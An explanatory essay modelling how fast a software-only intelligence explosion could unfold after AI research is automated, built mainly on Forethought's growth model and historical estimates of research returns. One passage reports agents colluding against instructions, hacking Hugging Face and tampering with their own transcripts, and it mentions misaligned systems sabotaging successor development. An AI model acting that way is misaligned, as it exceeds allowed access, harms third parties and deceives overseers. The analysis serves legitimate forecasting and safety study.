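# How much time a software-only intelligence explosion would leave after AI research is fully automated

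## The question and the terms it needs

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that years of progress fit into months, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It would begin with the automation of AI research, which people at AI companies now direct with growing help from AI models. If AI systems could do all of that research, each better system would also be a better researcher and would help build an even better one. Nobody knows whether this loop would speed up, how far it would run or how many months it would take. The answers affect how much time people would have to keep AI safe once they are no longer needed for AI research.

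Progress in AI comes from compute and from software. Compute is the hardware that developers use to build and run AI systems, and the operations that hardware performs. Software here means everything else that makes the systems better: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning after the main training run, the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a finished model, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers. This is much broader than the everyday sense, since even a better set of practice problems counts as software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, separates gains in efficiency, where a new system does the same work with less compute, from gains in capability, where it does things that earlier systems could not. The two overlap in practice, because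 a developer who finds a way to train a model with less compute can use the compute saved to train a larger one.

### Why software can move faster than hardware

Eth and Davidson argue that AI could become far more capable on the chips that already exist. They are replying to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who have often argued that an AI system, however clever, must wait for someone to design, manufacture and install better hardware.

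The delays range from months or less for software improvements to years for new chip factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and say that fine-tuning and similar improvements to a finished model take much less. A better chip design can go into production within weeks, but it matters little until many copies have been made. The paper estimates, from how fast NVIDIA's AI chip revenue has doubled, that manufacturers would need about twelve months to produce as many chips as already exist.

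*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad statement of the case, draws the same contrast. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write it, as did academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They observe that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. They also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies doing the automating have unmatched data on how their own staff work.

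Constant hardware is a simplifying assumption. Companies would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress even faster. Holding hardware constant isolates what software could do alone, which also matters for regulation because most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Forethought's March 2025 paper warns that fast software progress would soon make such measures outdated for the leading developers.

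### Earlier answers

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", but he gave no timescale in that passage.

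Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's claim into the question of how large a return an AI system gets when it reinvests its gains in improving itself. The paper opens with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in that pile led to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates two quantities that are easy to confuse, how much each turn of a loop gains and how long each turn takes, though it is not an argument by analogy, as Yudkowsky says.

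The second quantity is why Yudkowsky expected an AI system to work on its own code before it turned to chip factories. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year. Yudkowsky allowed for "months or years, or days or seconds" between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The range is so wide mostly because little could be measured in 2013.

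The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: how long would it take to get from a machine of roughly human ability to one that is radically superintelligent? According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He modeled the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. He expected the effort to surge once AI supplied most of it, and thought the difficulty would probably fall. He therefore judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

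Part of the case for falling difficulty was that a new human-level system might make easy gains, for example by buying much more hardware or reading the whole internet. One commenter in the reading group objected that neither step needs human-level intelligence, so developers would have taken both already. Later events support the objection. Developers have trained their models heavily on internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A fast takeoff would now have to come from the research loop itself, with much less help from unused resources.

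Others expected no explosion at all. Yudkowsky's paper describes a "fizzle", in which each further gain in ability takes exponentially more effort and self-improvement soon peters out. It also describes a "combustion", a view it attributes loosely to the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, no single system matters much, and growth speeds up without running away. By Hanson's figures, the world economy would still double every one to twelve months. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thinking would soon be stuck waiting for slower processes. More recently, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) have doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

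### Forethought's estimate and its units

In a March 2025 paper, Eth and Davidson asked whether the software loop would speed up or run down. In its August 2025 sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden asked how fast and how far it would go. Most of the numbers in this debate come from the sequel, and understanding them requires a few definitions.

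The starting point is ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research. This definition is vague, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, and the effects would be very different. Davidson and Houlden therefore specify that ASARA supplies, for each human researcher at the company, 30 AI systems of the same ability that each think 30 times as fast as a human. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 artificial ones, each doing a month of thinking in a day. Together they would supply 900 (30 × 30) times the research labour of the human researchers.

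The 900-fold increase can be checked against a separate estimate by Chan and colleagues of how large the workforce could be. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly half a million tokens. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for error. Frontier companies employ thousands, so the 900-fold increase is towards the low end of what existing hardware could support, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's do.

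The unit of AI progress is based on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. In recent years the effective compute behind leading AI systems has grown by about one OOM a year, and a "year of AI progress" means that much growth. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of it came from extra compute and half from better software, which means a factor of a little over three from each. With compute fixed, all the growth must come from software, so one year of AI progress takes two years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

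| Years of AI progress | Growth in effective compute | Years of software progress required, at the recent rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 times | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 6 |
| 6 | 1 million times | 12 |
| 10 | 10 billion times | 20 |

For a sense of scale, three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, which reasons through problems at length before answering. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they are assuming the next thousandfold increase would add as much ability as the last, and that this could be wrong in either direction.

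Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into the same period. Whether progress keeps accelerating after the first jump depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The estimate assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, test them for safety or assess legal risk. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

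Even so, the result differs considerably from the older answers. Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible, which is far quicker than anything Davidson and Houlden consider likely. Erdil and Barnett put the ceiling on gains in algorithms at tenfold, which amounts to a single year of AI progress, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve by at least several orders of magnitude. Unlike Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Davidson and Houlden can draw on a decade of measurements from modern machine learning, though they still had to guess at some of the most important inputs.

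### The window

From here on, "the window" means the calendar time between the deployment of ASARA and the point when AI progress reaches a stated amount. The headline 60% figure measures something slightly different: the chance that *some* twelve-month stretch holds more than three years of progress. If progress is accelerating, the fastest stretch may start well after deployment.

The window also has no single length, because people who agree on the speed of AI progress can disagree about where the window ends. Suppose that progress after ASARA ran at a steady four times its recent rate. The window would last three months for someone who thinks AI becomes unmanageable after one more year of progress at the recent rate, nine months for someone who thinks it takes three years of such progress, and a year and a half for someone who thinks it takes six.

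There are good reasons to place the end either early or late. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to be working alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Those agents fell short of ASARA, which suggests that trouble could come without much further progress. But Chan and colleagues also point out that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. A late endpoint can also require a great deal of progress. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, might bring 1,000 times as many copies thinking four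 times as fast. On that estimate, the 30,000 artificial researchers would become 30 million, thinking 120 times as fast as people, and each would surpass the best human expert by three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

The length of the window matters most to people who hope to have AI systems solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Under this plan, some of the AI researchers would work out how to keep their successors safe. Labour would be plentiful, since in a three-month window a system thinking 30 times as fast as a human would have seven and a half years of thinking time. But training runs and human checks would still take calendar time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that institutions would have no time for slow trial and error, and that some problems would arrive before any aligned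 superintelligence could help with them.

The plan also needs AI systems whose research people can trust from the first day of the window. Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee AI reliably is an unsolved problem, and they warn that misaligned systems could sabotage the development of their successors. If the window lasted several years, people could test the first alignment results on one generation of systems before relying on them for the next. If it lasted a few months, they might have to accept much of the alignment work based on assessments by the systems that produced it.

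## A growth model that turns research returns into months

During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while economic growth stayed roughly constant. In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones built a model that explains how both could happen. In his model, ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs ever more researchers to keep technology improving at the same rate. Davidson and Houlden apply Jones's equation to AI software but make one large change by having the software itself supply the researchers.

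### The growth equation

Let S stand for the level of AI software and R for the research input that goes into improving it. The equation is

improvement in S per month = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

where a is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the pace of progress. But researchers working in parallel repeat each other's experiments and wait for each other's results, so the gain is smaller. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, which means that doubling the input raises the pace by about 50%. They say they know of no good evidence for this value.

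The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At the middle value of 0.25, software that is 16 times better improves half as fast for the same research input.

Research input comes from cognitive labour (L) and from compute for experiments (C), because someone has to think of a new algorithm and then test it:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is labour's share. At 0.5, labour and compute matter equally, and twice the labour with the same compute yields about 1.4 times the research input. Putting this into the growth equation gives labour the exponent λ × α, or 0.3, which Davidson and Houlden call p. It is the number of times the pace of progress would double if a company suddenly doubled its research labour and changed nothing else. At 0.3, the pace would rise by 23%.

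### When software does the research

With a fixed staff of human researchers and fixed compute, each doubling of software takes 2^β, or 1.19, times as long as the one before, so the pace halves after four doublings. A company can offset this slowdown only by hiring more people or buying more chips.

Once AI research is automated, the supply of labour (L) depends on software (S). If doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or researchers that are twice as useful, then L doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(p − β), because better software increases the supply of labour (p) but makes further improvements harder to find (β). At the middle values, p (0.3) is slightly larger than β (0.25), so each doubling of S takes 2^(0.25 − 0.3), or 0.966, times as long as the last, and progress speeds up by about 3.5% per doubling.

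Nobody can observe p and β directly, but their ratio shows up in history. Suppose that compute is constant and human research labour grows at a steady rate. Software can then grow steadily only if the two forces balance, which requires

p × growth of labour = β × growth of software

The growth of software divided by the growth of labour is therefore p ÷ β. This ratio is r, the returns to software research: how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Effort is cumulative in the sense that 200 people working for a year count as twice as much as 100 people working for a year.) Replacing β with p ÷ r gives the rule at the centre of the model:

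next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling of software takes as long as the last. A doubling of research effort then yields one doubling of software, which supplies just enough labour for the next doubling to take the same time. If r is above 1, effort yields more than one doubling and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. The value of p doesn't affect whether the doublings speed up or slow down, but it determines how quickly the pace changes.

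| Symbol | Meaning | Middle value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ | How many times the pace doubles when research input doubles, after duplicated effort | 0.6 |
| α | Labour's share of research input; compute has the rest | 0.5 |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.25 |
| p = λ × α | How many times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.3 |
| r = p ÷ β | How many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | 1.2 |

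The middle value of r, 1.2, comes from records of past algorithmic progress, with several large adjustments. It is just above the threshold for acceleration, so the acceleration is weak. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. At r = 2.5, which Davidson and Houlden treat as typical of the cases where progress accelerates, software would have to double between five and six times.

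Chan and colleagues use the same equation with a single exponent for labour in place of p. In the case where every improvement makes AI cheaper to run, they find the same threshold, with progress accelerating if the labour exponent is larger than β. But they put the gap between the two at 0.39, while Davidson and Houlden's middle values give 0.05. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings with the larger gap, but would take 66 doublings to do so with the smaller one, even if r never fell.

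### What counts as a doubling

In this model, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many parallel copies of an AI system. Improvements that make the system think faster or better also count, and are converted into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

Converting ability into an equivalent number of researchers is hard to defend when the gain in ability is large. One reader of Forethought's paper objected that a superhuman researcher might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach in the same time. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter systems. In his example, a researcher who is one step better is worth three ordinary ones, and tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The model then treats every further step as another tripling that speeds up progress by the same factor, even after the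 implied number of copies has become absurd. Davidson thinks this combines two unrealistic assumptions, that ability can be exchanged for copies and that extra copies never stop helping, and he hopes they roughly cancel out.

In these units, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because better training efficiency also lets a developer build a more capable model, which they judge to be worth more than the same gain in the number of copies.

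At one doubling every three months, a year of software progress is four doublings. A year of total AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, so three years of total progress equal 24 doublings.

The distance to the effective limits needs the same conversion, and the paper is confusing here. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance at 6 to 16 years of AI progress, with a midpoint of 11. A footnote converts years into doublings at four a year, but these are doublings of effective compute, each worth about two doublings of software. If the simulations had used only four software doublings a year, the most distant limit would have been 64 doublings away, or eight years of total progress. No run could then have reached ten years of progress, yet 18% of the runs did so within one calendar year.

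An experiment that Lukas Finnveden described in the comments on the paper supports the same conclusion. Finnveden set r to its highest value, 3.6, and found about a 60% chance of getting ten years of progress in one year. A limit drawn uniformly from between 6 and 16 years has the same chance of exceeding 10. Eight doublings a year is therefore the conversion that fits the published results, and it puts the middle estimate of the limits, 11 years, 88 doublings away.

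The units are also imprecise because Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold rise in effective compute as four doublings, rounded up from 3.3. Without the rounding, three years of progress would take about 20 software doublings instead of 24.

### Why the model needs a ceiling

If r stayed above 1 for ever, software would become infinitely good on a definite date. Take r = 1.2 and a first doubling that lasts 0.375 months. Each later doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before, and the lengths of all the doublings, however many there are, add up to

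0.375 ÷ (1 − 0.966) ≈ 11 months

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than a year. No real software could do this, since no algorithm will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the problem to the mathematical form of such models, in which diminishing returns work the same way at every scale and so can slow progress but never stop it.

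Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling by hand. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the effective limits. If r starts at r₀, it falls to 1, and progress stops accelerating, once software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between its starting level and the limits. That fraction is one sixth if r starts at 1.2 and three quarters if it starts at 4.

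There is no direct evidence for this steady decline. Returns might collapse while software is still far from its limits, perhaps because the next big improvements need enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software has almost reached those limits. Davidson has since said that the model may be too aggressive when r starts high, because r could easily fall below 1 after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

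### The median case, step by step

The simulation takes four inputs. At their middle values, the initial speed-up is 8 (based mostly on surveys of AI researchers and simple estimates), r starts at 1.2, p is 0.3, and the limits are 88 doublings away.

1. Software recently doubled every 3 months. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 months, or 11.4 days.
2. The exponent for the next doubling is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) is 0.966, the second doubling takes 11.0 days.
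3. After the first doubling, r falls by 1.2 ÷ 88 = 0.0136, to 1.186. The exponent shrinks to −0.047 and the third doubling takes 10.7 days.
4. Repeating this for 24 doublings and adding up their lengths gives 7.3 months.

| Years of AI progress since ASARA | Software doublings | r at that point | Length of the next doubling | Months since ASARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
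| 1 | 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 days | 5.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 |

At a constant pace, 24 doublings of 0.375 months each would take 9 months. The feedback loop shortens this by less than two months, because r drops below 1 after about 15 doublings and progress then starts to slow. Software progress starts at 8 times its pre-ASARA pace and peaks at about 11 times. In the median case, the window is therefore short mainly because of the initial jump in speed, and only slightly because of the acceleration that follows.

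Halving the speed-up to 4 doubles every figure in the last column, so three years of progress would take almost 15 months. Changing r does not change every figure by the same factor. If r started at 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, the first doubling would still take 11 days, but three years of progress would take about 27 months. If r started at 3.6, three years of progress would take less than three months.

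The choice of units matters less. If the limits were 44 doublings away, as the footnote literally implies, three years of progress would take about 10 months. If three years of progress meant 20 doublings, it would take a little over 6 months. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate of recent progress, in which software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Using this instead of the six-month figure would shorten every doubling by a quarter. But AI may already have contributed to the faster pace, so also applying the full speed-up of 8 could count some of its help twice.

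### The assumptions and which way they push

Assuming **constant compute** makes the modelled explosion too slow. Davidson estimates that compute growing at its recent rate would directly add half a year of AI progress to each calendar year. It would also speed up software research, which would add about another half-year if r is 0.5.

Growing compute also makes the threshold at r = 1 matter less. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* works out what happens below the threshold if compute keeps growing exponentially. Each gain in software leads to a further gain r times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − r) times the initial gain. This loop doubles the rate of progress at r = 0.5 and multiplies it by five at r = 0.8, but the rate doesn't keep rising. Davidson's quick best guess is that the loop and faster growth in the number and quality of AI researchers would together make software improve 3.3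 times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 2.1 times as fast.

Assuming **no pauses by people** has the opposite effect and shortens the modelled window. The window is so short that even brief pauses would lengthen it considerably. Three one-month reviews would extend the median case from about seven months to ten.

The assumption about **substituting labour for compute** also speeds up the modelled progress, and the result depends heavily on it. The formula for R has what economists call an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With α at 0.5, each hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold increase in research input, without limit. By the time the median case reaches three years of progress, research labour has doubled 24 times, to about 17 million times its level when ASARA arrived, while compute for experiments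 has not grown. If the elasticity were below 1, the fixed stock of compute would eventually cap research input, however many AI researchers there were and however clever they became.

**Capabilities scaling as before** is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. Davidson and Houlden call it arguably aggressive, because developers may have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data now that they can't rely on existing text. The assumption would be too cautious if new architectures made better use of extra compute. When a reader asked how automated researchers could find another source of data as rich as the internet, Davidson called data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to generate much of their own data, though they could target the skills that most needed improvement.

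All the equations assume a smooth and stable relationship between effort and progress. They treat software as improving continuously, whereas real AI systems come in generations that take time to train. They also assume that each doubling of cumulative effort produces a predictable number of software doublings. Eth and Davidson support this by pointing to other technologies, such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for decades by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. They admit that this evidence is indirect and that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis.

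The historical data also come from a period when researchers, compute and software all grew together. In a software-only explosion, research labour would grow rapidly while compute stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research under unbalanced growth as future work.

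## Historical data on the returns to software research

Researchers can estimate r, the returns to software research, from the history of a field of AI. They divide the number of times the efficiency of the field's algorithms doubled over some period by the number of times the research effort behind them doubled. If efficiency doubled four times while the number of researchers doubled three times, r was about 1.3. The definition of r refers to cumulative research effort, but the current number of researchers can be used instead if the field grows exponentially, because both then double equally often.

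Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then all at Epoch AI, call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They consider it good only for rough estimates, because it assumes that effort and efficiency have both settled into steady exponential growth. They prefer to fit the growth equation directly to the data while allowing for random fluctuations. Where data are scarce, they use Bayesian statistics, starting with a broad range of plausible values for each parameter and narrowing it as far as the data allow.

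### Computer vision and other fields

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate for computer vision, which they consider the best data available. Epoch found that between 2012 and 2022 the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by counting the unique authors in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, whose papers touched on both computer vision and deep learning. The median estimate of r was 1.4, and Eth and Davidson give the 5th to 95th percentiles as 0.8 to 2.4. Under the simple ratio, an r of 1.4 means research effort doubled about every twelve and a half months.

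That estimate uses one average rate of progress for the whole decade, so it can't show whether returns were getting worse along the way. Eth and Davidson also collected estimates from other fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training systems, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Covers the amount of data needed, not compute |
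| Computer chess | 0.8 | Makes little use of deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Makes little use of deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Makes little use of deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Very rough measure of research effort |

The estimate in the last row comes from a quick calculation. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

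I would not dismiss the chess figure as quickly as its place in the table suggests.

Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1. It also has much better records of progress than the other fields, because the playing strength of successive engines is easy to test. Those records show that progress can be uneven. The efficiency of Stockfish, the open-source engine that Erdil and colleagues studied, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

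For comparison, Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the gains attributed to research spending came from mass production and experience. Much of that spending also went to experiments, whereas r for a software explosion covers only labour.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these records leave out. Improvements made after the main training run might double r, and so might gains in capability, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. In a footnote, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming constant hardware and no deliberate slowdown, though they hesitated to publish the figure in case readers anchored on it. An explosion depends mainly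 on r exceeding 1, but long training runs could also prevent one, so the figure isn't quite the probability that r exceeds 1.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

About four months later, Davidson and Houlden replaced this range with a chain of explicit adjustments.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
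| Software also improves after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

**Capability gains.** A developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a model with twice the effective compute. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that this is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2.

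The final result is very sensitive to this choice. With every other step unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of 1.0, exactly on the threshold, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. Chan and colleagues use a simpler assumption, which they call potentially questionable, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. This is equivalent to a factor of 1, which would lower Forethought's final estimate of r to 0.6.

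**Post-training improvements.** Eth and Davidson had raised r by up to a factor of two to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompting, partly because Anthropic had informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by only 1.45 because developers may soon run out of ways to improve the same base model, though they don't derive that exact number. The adjustment also counts the extra progress without counting any extra research effort, which is reasonable only if the number of people working on post-training grew about as fast as the number of other researchers.

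AI companies kept buying chips, so their researchers could run more experiments of a given size each year. Some of the progress credited to labour in the historical data therefore came from growth in compute, which would stop in a software-only explosion. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for this, because they think the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so companies could not run many more such experiments than before.

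Their own growth equation can be used to check the size of this cut. With labour and compute equally important, a cut of a quarter is correct if the useful supply of experiments grew about a third as fast as research labour. If the supply grew as fast as labour, the cut should be a half, leaving r at about 0.8. If the supply did not grow at all, no cut is needed and r stays at about 1.6.

**Fixed hardware scale.** More compute also let researchers work at new scales, where improvements may have been easier to find. OpenAI excluded these improvements by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition. On that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch's study, and Davidson and Houlden multiply r by the ratio of the two. But the OpenAI data end in 2019 and Epoch's in 2022, and the methods differ in other ways,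 so the ratio may reflect more than the effect of scale.

**Worsening returns.** In most fields, improvements get harder to find faster than they have in software, and AI software may come to resemble those fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. Starting from an r of 1.7, each order of magnitude of improvement would lower r by 0.17. At one order of magnitude every two years, software would improve by three orders of magnitude by 2030, lowering r by about 0.5. The size of this reduction depends on when ASARA is assumed to arrive. An earlier arrival would leave r higher, unless faster software progress had used up the easy gains sooner.

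The two upward steps multiply r by almost three, and the three downward steps divide it by more than three. The final value is close to the original 1.4 only because these steps nearly cancel out. Since r is just 20% above the threshold, a modest error in any one step could put it below.

### Where the 60% comes from

Davidson and Houlden say that progress will probably accelerate after the initial jump, with a probability of about 60%. They get this figure by taking their median of 1.2 and setting bounds three times lower and three times higher, at 0.4 and 3.6. Between the bounds they use a log-uniform distribution, which makes every doubling of r equally likely, so that r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The probability that r exceeds 1 is then

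ln(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.28 ÷ 2.20 ≈ 58%

The 60% probability follows from the median and the decision to allow a factor of three on either side, not directly from any data set. The width matters fairly little, since a factor of two would give 63% and a factor of ten would give 54%. The median matters much more. With a factor of three, a median of 0.8 would give 40%, 1.0 would give 50% and 1.7 would give 74%. Several of the alternative choices above would move the median by that much, so 60% is best read as "slightly more likely than not".

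### What should count as better software

Converting capability into extra researchers is the most speculative step, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from the cost of running AI alone. They start again from 1.4, which is based on training efficiency, and convert it to running efficiency. If developers can halve a model's size without losing performance, it costs half as much to run but only a quarter as much to train, because a smaller model also needs less data. Each doubling of training efficiency may therefore bring as little as half a doubling of running efficiency, so they lower r to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make finished models cheaper to run, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or training a small model to imitate a large one. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability.

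This check is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out all three downward adjustments from the main estimate, even though compute would be just as fixed and returns would have had just as long to get worse. Applying the same reductions would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. That may be too large a reduction, since some ways of reducing the compute needed to run models take little compute to develop. Still, Forethought's case for acceleration appears to rely heavily on AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

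The conversion from training efficiency to running efficiency is also uncertain. In OpenAI's image-recognition data, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16, which suggests that the two can improve at nearly the same rate. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. They argue that a proper measure of software would include both, but say nobody has worked out how to weigh one against the other.

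*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency determines how much research a given amount of compute can supply, and capability determines what share of research tasks still needs a human. This distinction is useful for studying the lead-up to full automation. Once ASARA has arrived, however, no research tasks need a human, so this definition of capability doesn't measure how much a smarter AI researcher contributes compared with several ordinary ones.

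### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended Epoch's method to language models, which matter most here because ASARA will probably be built on them. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

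Taken at face value, these numbers are stronger evidence for acceleration than Forethought's 1.2. But they correspond to Forethought's starting estimate, before any adjustment for fixed compute. The parameters behind them also look odd. The exponent on research effort averages 1.4 across the three fields, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort should keep the exponent below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio between the parameters is more reliable than the parameters themselves.

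It is also unclear how labour was measured. Chan and colleagues say it was by the number of unique authors in a field, whereas Ho and Whitfill say it was by the number of papers, which they chose partly because more productive researchers publish more. Both measures miss ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that owes much to computer vision.

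Counting only a field's specialists can overstate the growth of research effort. Erdil and colleagues observe that when a field is new, the number of specialists grows much faster than the wider community whose work also contributes, because it starts from almost nothing. Deep learning was new in 2012. If the counts overstate the growth of effort, the true r is higher than the estimates. The true r could instead be lower if the neighbouring fields that supplied ideas were growing even faster than the number of specialists.

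Erdil and colleagues also found that often no available measure of research effort predicted progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. The historical record is frequently too short or too smooth to show that research effort drove progress, let alone how strongly.

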